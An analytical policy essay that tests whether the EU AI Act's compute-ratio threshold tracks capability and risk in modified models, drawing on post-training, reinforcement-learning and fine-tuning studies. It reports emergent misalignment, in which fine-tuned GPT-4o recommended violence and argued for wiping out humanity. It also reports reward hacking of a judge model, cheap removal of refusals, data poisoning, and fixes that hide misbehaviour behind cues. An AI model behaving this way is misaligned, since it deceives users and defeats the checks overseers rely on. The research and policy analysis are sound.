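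The same amount of fine-tuning compute does not change every model's capability equally. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments with small models in which better pretraining led to higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning. More pretraining data also made scores rise faster during reinforcement learning. A modifier who starts from a strong model therefore gains more capability per FLOP, but the ratio is smaller because the model took more compute to pretrain.

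### Large gains for under 1% of the compute

The estimate that techniques applied after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

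compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to reach the same score without the technique. A gain of 5 means that C′ is five times C. To match the technique with more of the original training, a modifier would have to add four times the original compute, which is a compute ratio of 400%.

They did no experiments of their own. They usually found a published case in which a small model with the technique outperformed a larger model without it, and took the difference in training compute as a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken over 20 times as much compute.

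| Technique | Cost relative to original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 0 | Over 9 on many tests |
| WebGPT (fine-tuning to use a web browser) | 0.01% | Over 13 on answering questions |
| Toolformer | 0.1% | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | 0.31% | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests |
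| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Minerva's training data | 10% | Over 67 on mathematics, about 5 on science and engineering |

(The 10% for Minerva is presumably a rough figure for the whole family, since the token counts give between 3% and 21%.)

Compute used and capability gained are barely correlated in this table. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any individual estimate, and that a gain on one benchmark is narrower than the general improvement that more pretraining would bring. The models are also old, and people mostly publish techniques that worked. But these problems would have to be very severe for the compute ratio to be a good measure of capability gains, because the gains are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the ratio would suggest. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) presented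 the finding to governments.

Heim and Koessler accept that such techniques help but doubt that they let a model "leapfrog" whole generations of pretraining. They expect a model with ten or a hundred times the compute to stay ahead, particularly since some techniques work better on larger models. OpenAI's recent history is evidence against this. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Any threshold derived from pretraining loss, such as the 15% proposal, would treat these two models as nearly identical.

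### Adding different kinds of compute

The compute ratio counts all the FLOP in a modification equally, regardless of the type of training. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues against adding pretraining and post-training compute together. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to capability. A FLOP spent on reasoning training now seems to increase capability much more than a FLOP spent on further pretraining.

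Their main example is the step from GPT-4o to o1. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. They guess that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argue that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. The guess could be wrong, since OpenAI has not published the figures. They also tested o1 on its high setting, which uses a lot of computation on each answer, so the gains didn't come from training alone.

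The obvious repair is to give reinforcement learning a greater weight:

weighted ratio = (w × reinforcement-learning compute + other compute) ÷ training compute of the original model

Nobody knows what w should be. For R1-Zero to count as a modification of one third, w would have to be about 9 if its ratio is 3.6%, and about 70 if it is 0.5%. The right w would also differ between subjects, since the run that greatly improved R1's mathematics did little for its software engineering. Epoch AI doesn't propose a weight. It recommends researching better measures and using compute alongside tests, and it still thinks compute is useful for picking models that deserve scrutiny.

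### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Leading labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the evidence on the current balance is indirect. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At these rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would catch up within about half a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as the labs' total budgets.

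At least one company seems to have gone past that point. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the base model, a ratio above 100%. Digital Applied calls this the only such disclosure by any lab, but it is a marketing company and a weak source for it. The direction does fit with Lambert (2026), *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given in November, which says that post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

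*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also gives some evidence on how much reinforcement learning is worth doing. It fits a joint scaling law to small models and estimates that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Relative to pretraining compute, these are 25% and 39%, on either side of the one-third threshold. The models are tiny by current standards, so this evidence is weak. If the share keeps rising with scale, a company that applies the best amount of reinforcement learning to somebody else's base model would normally become a provider.

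This makes the one-third rule more likely to matter in practice than it seemed in 2025, but it doesn't make the ratio a better guide to capability. As original developers do more post-training, the denominator also comes to mix different kinds of compute, so a ratio of 10% will mean something different for a base model than for one that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Much compute, little change

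The ratio can also be high for a modification that did very little. Scaling laws predict this when a developer simply continues the original training. Published examples are scarce, probably because few companies announce that expensive training barely changed a model.

In some cases pretraining even makes the final model worse. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) compared small models that started from pretrained weights with models trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining helped when the new data were limited, but once there was as much new data as a fresh model would need, the pretrained models ended up worse. A modifier in that position could reach a very high ratio and still end up with a worse model than if they had started from scratch.

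More reinforcement learning can make a model worse if the scoring is flawed. DeepSeek saw this when it used another model to judge how helpful answers were. The scores kept rising during training while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to write answers that the judge scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used such scoring only for the last 400 steps of R1's final stage. A mathematics test alone would have shown little gain from that 1,700-step stage. It raised R1's score on AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but on AlpacaEval, which compares answers by how much a judge prefers them, the score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

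### The cases side by side

The table below lists the main cases in ascending order of compute ratio. The gains are only roughly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and a ten-point gain at the bottom of a scale is not equivalent to one in the middle. The list also over-represents successes. Even so, the larger gains are not concentrated towards the bottom of the table, as they would be if the ratio tracked capability well. The biggest gain has one of the lowest ratios. Only Code Llama 70B has a ratio above one third, and its gain is similar to those at 3%, 14% and 25%. Lowering the threshold from one third to 15% would include the 34-billion Code Llama and the smallest Minerva, but would still exclude both reasoning models.

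| Modification | Compute ratio | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B, instruction training | 0.2% | HumanEval | 48.8% → 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base to R1-Zero | About 0.5% in FLOP, 3.6% in chip-hours | AIME 2024 | 15.6% → 77.9% |
| PaLM 540B to Minerva | 3% | MATH | 8.8% → 33.6% |
| PaLM 540B to Minerva | 3% | GSM8k | 56.5% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | Under 10% (a guess) | GPQA Diamond | 48% → 77% |
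| PaLM 62B to Minerva | 14% | MATH | 4.4% → 27.6% |
| PaLM 8B to Minerva | 21% | MATH | 1.5% → 14.1% |
| Llama 2 34B to Code Llama | 25% | HumanEval | 22.6% → 48.8% |
| Llama 2 70B to Code Llama | 50% | HumanEval | 30.5% → 53.0% |

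## How well the ratio tracks changes in risk

A modification can make a model more dangerous in two ways. It can increase the model's capabilities or, as Williams and colleagues describe, compromise the safety features that the original developer put in place. The compute ratio is a poor guide to capability, but large gains do usually take a substantial training run, such as the more than 10,000 steps for which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Undoing safety training can take far less, about 40 steps.

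### Adding capability and weakening safety training

A capability gain can raise risk without anybody intending it. If a security company trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software, the model also becomes better at finding flaws for an attacker. How much this matters depends on how capable the model already was, and Williams and colleagues expect modifications of highly capable models to be the most likely to create unacceptable risks. Yet the one-third rule sets its highest thresholds, in FLOP, for the models that took the most compute to train.

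Safety training mostly changes a model's propensities, while the knowledge needed to answer a dangerous request usually stays in the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. Refusing is more a habit than a skill, but the same asymmetry seems to apply to it. Teaching a model chemistry means getting many facts into the weights. Training it to stop refusing only has to change which of two responses the model gives, and it can already produce both. Deliberately removing a model's safeguards therefore takes little compute and leaves most of its capabilities intact.

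### Safety lost by accident

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that developers can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. According to Williams and colleagues, the study found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets was enough, both for open models and for models that customers could fine-tune only through an API.

Later experiments give a more mixed picture. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their parameters for every token. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on ordinary answers written by people. After only 5 to 10 steps, the model was mildly incoherent and gave some misaligned responses, meaning malicious or unethical ones.

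But harmless training sometimes has almost no effect on safety. GPT-4o refused 99.0% of harmful requests both before and after Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on 5,400 examples of secure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on datasets of good answers and found that misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Both studies used clean datasets of correct answers, and a company's own records are likely to be messier. A modifier with a harmless dataset can only find out whether the safety training has survived by testing the model.

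### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw, such as file permissions that were too loose. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

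About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight test questions were misaligned. That figure is somewhat inflated because Betley and colleagues picked those questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 4.7%.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, training on secure code in one and on insecure code presented as educational in the other. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). This suggests that the insecure code caused the effect only when the data implied that the assistant was willing to harm the user.

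Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and ran a wider set of tests. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (a test of deception) | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Alignment (completing 240 neutral sentences) | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
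| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on secure code. The insecure model's rate is well below 20%, but the difference between the two models is still large. As the last row of the table shows, a modifier who only checked that the model still refused harmful requests would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

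Wang and colleagues got stronger effects than insecure code produces by training on 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong, though with code it took three quarters. A careless company could plausibly let a quarter of its examples be wrong by accident.

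The same fine-tuning can affect some models much more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, nearly all of them twice, and only two became misaligned both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with model size. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models with one recipe on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and effect. They scored each model by how far it moved from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible behaviour (1). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

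Both extreme scores have possible explanations. Ministral lost nearly seven points of capability in training, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes, and the fine-tuning method modified only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Without those two models, the scores still range from 0.079 to 0.306, a spread nobody could have predicted from the compute.

### The compute ratio of the insecure-code experiments

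OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or training compute, so an estimate of the ratio needs three assumptions:

- Each training example is 500 tokens long.
- GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, the outside estimate that Schreiber and Goldstein use.
- Its original training took 10^25 FLOP, the figure behind the European Commission's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk.

The formula for full fine-tuning then gives

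6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6,000 × 500) = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

3.6 × 10^18 ÷ 10^25 = 3.6 × 10^−7

or about 0.00004%. The one-third threshold is more than 900,000 times higher. If the examples were ten times as long, or GPT-4o had taken a tenth of the assumed compute, the threshold would still be more than 90,000 times higher.

An open model gives a check that needs no guess about size. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA to train DeepSeek-V3.1 on 5,400 examples, and it showed the largest effect of any model they tested. V3.1 descends from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Since LoRA takes about two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, the ratio is at most

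(2/3) × (5,400 × 500) ÷ (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−7

Within a single run, more compute produced more misalignment. After 8 of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared later, when little of the task was left to learn. Across the models that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the task performance on average.

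But the ratio stops tracking risk when the modifier changes something other than the amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. Both runs processed the same examples, so their compute ratios were the same.

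The choice of fine-tuning method can even reverse the relationship between compute and risk. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to only 0.3%, although full fine-tuning used about 50% more compute. They think full fine-tuning is flexible enough to teach the model the narrow task alone, while LoRA teaches it through a general tendency to misbehave. The result may not extend to other models. It also didn't extend to training on bad medical advice, where full fine-tuning of the same model led to about 22% misaligned answers.

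### The cause, and whether the damage is reversible

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature was normally most active on speech by morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned models, the bad answers became rarer. They suggest that a model learns many such personas in pretraining, and that training on bad code or advice strengthens a persona that would plausibly give it, which then affects everything else the model does.

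If this is right, so little compute is enough because the model had already learned the persona in pretraining, as it had the abilities that light training brings out.

The persona account has support but is not settled. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar direction in Qwen's internal activity, and removing it from a misaligned model cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when they pushed the model away from that direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. Another explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of alignment training, so the base model's behaviour reappears. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the evidence for the rival accounts comes from different models, data and training setups.

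Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned version of GPT-4o on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the code that had caused the misalignment. In a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to their original levels.

More recent work is less encouraging. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to correct a model's misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect was an artefact of the length of the responses in the training data. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Domingues and colleagues add that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt contains the right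 cue.

*An Emergent Mirage* concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. This brittleness may make accidental cases less common, but it doesn't make the compute ratio a better measure of risk. If a change in response length or learning rate can determine whether a model turns malicious, a reviewer can learn very little about that risk from the number of FLOP.

### Training that improves conduct

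The repair of GPT-4o also shows that a tiny modification can make a model safer. Under the same assumptions as before, fine-tuning on 120 examples takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, which is 7 × 10^−9 of the pretraining compute and one fiftieth of the compute used for the fine-tuning that caused the damage.

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that good conduct can also generalise. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a quite different test, which put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so even a well-meant modification can look better than it is.

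The secure and insecure versions of GPT-4o show most directly that the ratio does not indicate the direction of a change in risk. Both started from the same model and trained on the same number of examples, and their compute ratios alone cannot distinguish them.

### Is it fair to judge the ratio by risk?

The Commission could reply that the one-third rule is meant to settle who has to document and assess a modified model, not to measure risk. For models without systemic risk this is mostly a good answer, since 6,000 extra examples barely affect the copyright policy or the summary of training content. The documentation is a partial exception, because it must include the model's evaluation results, and a short fine-tuning run can make those wrong.

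The reply is weaker for models with systemic risk, because the legal test concerns changes in that risk. The experiments don't contradict the Commission's prediction of a significant change above one third, but they show that a model's behaviour can change drastically with a millionth of the threshold compute. It is debatable whether this amounts to a change in *systemic* risk. A chatbot that gives malicious answers a few per cent of the time is unpleasant but not obviously a large-scale danger, though a leading model that no longer refuses to help with chemical weapons comes much closer to being one.

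The rule also relies on the original provider to foresee how modifications below one third will affect systemic risk. This treats the effects of smaller modifications as easier to foresee, but the evidence suggests that size has little to do with how foreseeable they are. Meta could presumably have guessed that training Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens of mostly code would make it better at programming, but fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 6,000 pieces of insecure code had effects that surprised researchers.

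A provider can foresee that people will fine-tune its model and that this will sometimes weaken the safety training. It can test the effects by fine-tuning the model itself, and Williams and colleagues report that some developers already experiment with such modifications and leave a safety margin in their capability assessments. It can also assess the model as though it had no safeguards. If the model would be harmless even then, it doesn't much matter which small modification removes the safeguards.

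But that approach fails for models that are safe only because of their safeguards, and the heavier duties exist largely for models with dangerous capabilities. For these models, the provider would need to know what a particular modification will do. The results above depended on the data, the learning rate and the method, and some also depended on chance. For example, Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in one of two otherwise identical runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered letting providers plan for certain kinds and amounts of change in advance, as the AI Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning. But that would require a guaranteed limit on behavioural change, which no known technique provides.

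It also matters who has access to the modified model. A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer keeps the weights, so it can test the result before the customer uses it. But a provider that has published its weights may never learn that a modification exists, and below one third the rule still leaves that provider responsible for a modified model it has no access to. The modifier has no duty as a provider to test the model and may not realise that the model's safeguards have weakened.

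A third defence is that a lower threshold would catch a huge number of harmless modifications, and it clearly would. To catch the insecure-code version of GPT-4o, the threshold would have to be below 0.00004%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter example model on 500 million tokens has a ratio about ninety times that, so almost every fine-tuned model would exceed the threshold. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows fine-tuning.

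Even a threshold that low would not separate the secure version of GPT-4o from the insecure one. This is a reason to leave the threshold alone and use something other than compute to decide which small modifications need testing, such as whether the modifier has altered the safeguards. It is hard to say how urgent this is. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, but they note that it is hard to prove a modification was to blame, and that news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model.

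## Measuring the data used and the change in the weights

Since the amount of compute doesn't distinguish a harmless small modification from a harmful one, a reviewer might instead examine the training data or compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. Neither requires capability tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues include both among their proxies, measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model, and leave the question of how well they predict a change in behaviour to experiments. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question, though most used mathematics problems and fairly small open models.

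### What to count in a dataset

Tokens are the simplest thing to count. For full fine-tuning, dividing new tokens by original tokens gives the compute ratio again, so only the absolute number of new tokens adds information. That number doesn't depend on the size of the model, and it is the same whether the training uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Long runs of continued pretraining, which can put a lot of new knowledge into a model, would show up in a token count.

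Counting distinct text corrects for repetition. Model G's developer repeated the same 61 billion tokens so often that a modifier who trains the model once on 61 billion tokens of new text reaches a compute ratio of only 0.6%, despite doubling the distinct text used to train it.

Data is harder to define in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers. By Thinking Machines Lab's figures, R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers to at most about 330,000 questions, 16 to each, and an answer could run to thousands of tokens.

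Thinking Machines Lab measures the information that training supplies. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the only outside information is each answer's score, which carries about one bit if the answer is simply marked right or wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, each token carries up to about one bit. By this rough estimate, R1-Zero's training supplied no more information than 5.3 million tokens of example text, about the length of a few dozen novels. Measured in bits, R1-Zero would therefore seem a very small modification, although its score on AIME rose by 62 points.

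Another option is to measure how varied the data is, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest doing with simple word statistics or the spread of difficulty across the examples. A varied dataset suggests an attempt to change the model broadly. A dataset of radiology reports and a dataset about dangerous viruses would both score low, so a reviewer also needs to know the subject matter. Quantisation uses no training data, and pruning may not either, so these measures can miss both.

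### Large gains from about a thousand examples

Two studies from early 2025 show how little the volume of data can matter. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write its reasoning and an answer for each. They planned to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so they removed most questions that it or a smaller version of it could already solve, along with badly formatted examples. They then drew 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of the answers were correct according to their automatic grader, but they kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

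Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. If the original model had trained on only 5 trillion tokens, a deliberately low guess, fine-tuning would have used less than 0.003% of the pretraining compute.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They took solutions from official answer keys, human experts and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and kept those with the clearest structure and the most self-checking. For comparison, they trained the model on two public datasets more than a hundred times as large. In the table, MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

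| Study | Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| | Random choice from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| | Chosen for variety alone | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| | Chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| | The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
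| | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| | NuminaMath, random sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The two studies also tested the model differently, and their scores for it before any training differ by ten points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but some are too large to dismiss. Training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath made the model much worse at mathematics, while training on 817 from LIMO made it much better. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples took 56 times as many chip-hours as training on the best 1,000, and the model solved only one more AIME problem.

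Variety is no better a predictor. The thousand examples chosen for variety alone left the AIME score unchanged. On MATH500, though, any thousand examples from the pool produced most of the gain, so the choice of examples seems to matter most on hard problems.

Both groups think that the original model already had the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues write that their fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples. The older model, which had seen a smaller amount of good mathematical text in pretraining, reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. So one can infer little about the result from the number of examples without also knowing what the original model had learned.

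Some of the apparent effect of the training may have another cause. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised their AIME score to 56.7% by making the model keep thinking past the point where it would have stopped, and found that scores rose steadily with thinking time. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models without the fine-tuning, and traced it mainly to cutting the thinking short at the lower settings. This doesn't account for the jump from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came from the training alone.

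Measuring data relative to the original training data can also understate the effect of malicious documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of these documents altered models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on 20 times as much clean data. The same interference was therefore a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, so a threshold set as a percentage of the original data could miss such interference there too. The number of documents needed may still vary, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to malicious pretraining data depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

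### The content of the data

A reviewer can read the data to learn which abilities the modifier was trying to change and in which direction. The amount of data would not distinguish a thousand examples of a model declining dangerous requests from a thousand of it complying. The data may also show where an ability came from. The reasoning in *s1* came from Gemini, which neither the compute ratio nor the number of examples would show.

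The quality of the examples matters too, even when their number is fixed. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades. The model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the model trained on the worst. In a separate test, replacing 500 easy problems with 500 hard ones raised the AIME score by 16 points. A token count would reflect part of these differences, because better solutions and harder problems tend to involve longer reasoning.

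A description of the fine-tuning data has to cover the quality of the answers as well as their subject, because the secure and insecure code that produced such different versions of GPT-4o would both be labelled "programming". Judging the quality of answers about code or medicine takes an expert or a capable model.

Reading a random sample is often enough. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Sampling fails when the harmful examples are a tiny fraction of a huge dataset, in which case an automatic filter has to check every example.

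Even a reviewer who reads the whole dataset can't tell what the training will do to the model. Researchers who knew exactly what was in the insecure-code dataset did not expect the model to start recommending violence. The data's content is most useful for deciding which tests to run. If a dataset is full of chemistry, the reviewer should test the model on chemistry, and if it contains no refusals, check whether the model still refuses.

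### Five measures of the change

Comparing the weights before and after training avoids the question of what the data meant. For one weight matrix, write W for the original and W′ for the modified version. The update is the difference between them:

ΔW = W′ − W

The number of parameters trained is the number of values that training could change. A LoRA of rank 16 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable parameters, 0.8% as many as the matrix itself.

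The share of weights changed is the fraction of entries in W′ that differ from those in W. It can be very different from the share trained. For example, when a modifier merges a LoRA into the model, the product of the two small trained matrices is full-sized, so nearly every entry of W changes slightly.

The rank of the update is the number of independent patterns it contains. A rank-1 update responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. A rank-16 LoRA can combine at most 16 such pairs, while an unrestricted update to this matrix could combine up to 4,096.

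The norm measures the overall size of the update and can be defined in several ways. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose one modifier changes a single weight by 1, and another changes 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The Frobenius norm is 1 in both cases, but the L1 norm is 1 for the first modifier and 100 for the second. Anyone setting a threshold would therefore have to specify which norm to use.

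The fifth measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two models' output probabilities, so it measures the effect of the change in the weights.

| Measure | Value for a rank-16 LoRA on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 131,072, or 0.8% as many as the matrix holds |
| Share of weights changed | Close to 100% after merging, before any rounding |
| Rank of the update | At most 16 out of 4,096, or 0.4% |
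| Norm of the update | Depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of training |
| KL divergence | Depends on the same things and on the prompts used to compare the models |

### How KL divergence works

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The original model gives the first with a probability of 90% and the second with 10%. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The KL divergence of the modified model from the original takes the logarithm of how much more or less likely each answer has become, and averages these using the modified model's probabilities:

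0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means the two sets of probabilities are identical. One way to understand 0.31 nats is as the evidence each answer gives about which of the two models produced it. When the modified model is answering, each answer typically multiplies the odds in its favour by e^0.31, or about 1.4, so ten answers typically move even odds to about 22 to 1.

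The direction matters. Averaging with the original model's probabilities instead gives

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.23

The two divergences differ more when a model starts doing something it almost never did before. If a model used to refuse a certain request 99.9% of the time and now refuses it half the time, the divergence is 2.76 nats when weighted by the modified model's probabilities and 0.69 when weighted by the original's. A reviewer looking for new misbehaviour would do better to weight by the modified model's probabilities.

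To estimate the divergence over full-length answers, the reviewer samples answers from one model, calculates the log probability of each answer under both models, and averages the difference. The divergence grows with the length of the answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer reaches 10 nats, so a figure means little unless the reviewer states whether it is per token or per answer.

### Large gains from small updates

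Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's abilities while leaving most of its weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning they differed by at most 0.00001. For R1-Zero the figure was 86%, even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

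The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in the model, and the updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The resulting models did at least as well on almost every test, and their final weights were nearly identical to those from ordinary training.

They attribute the pattern to the data. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on answers it was already fairly likely to give, so the weights don't have to change much. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers likewise left 91% of the weights unchanged, while training on pairs of better and worse answers from other sources left only about 7% unchanged.

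Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the unchanged weights to a more mundane cause, rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.05, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, so if a training step moves a weight by 0.0001, the weight rounds back to its old value. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a format with more digits, the model performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged.

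The two accounts are consistent, since rounding is most likely to erase small updates. But the share of weights changed is a poor legal measure, because the same training with the same result could count as changing 14% of a model or nearly all of it, depending on how many digits the modifier kept. Quantisation presents the opposite problem, since it alters nearly every weight but is meant to leave behaviour much the same.

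The rank of the weight update is no better as a measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces updates of nearly full rank, yet Thinking Machines Lab got the same performance from LoRA at rank 1. It attributes this to the model receiving so little information that even the smallest adapter can store it. A rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and the mathematics experiment supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's training.

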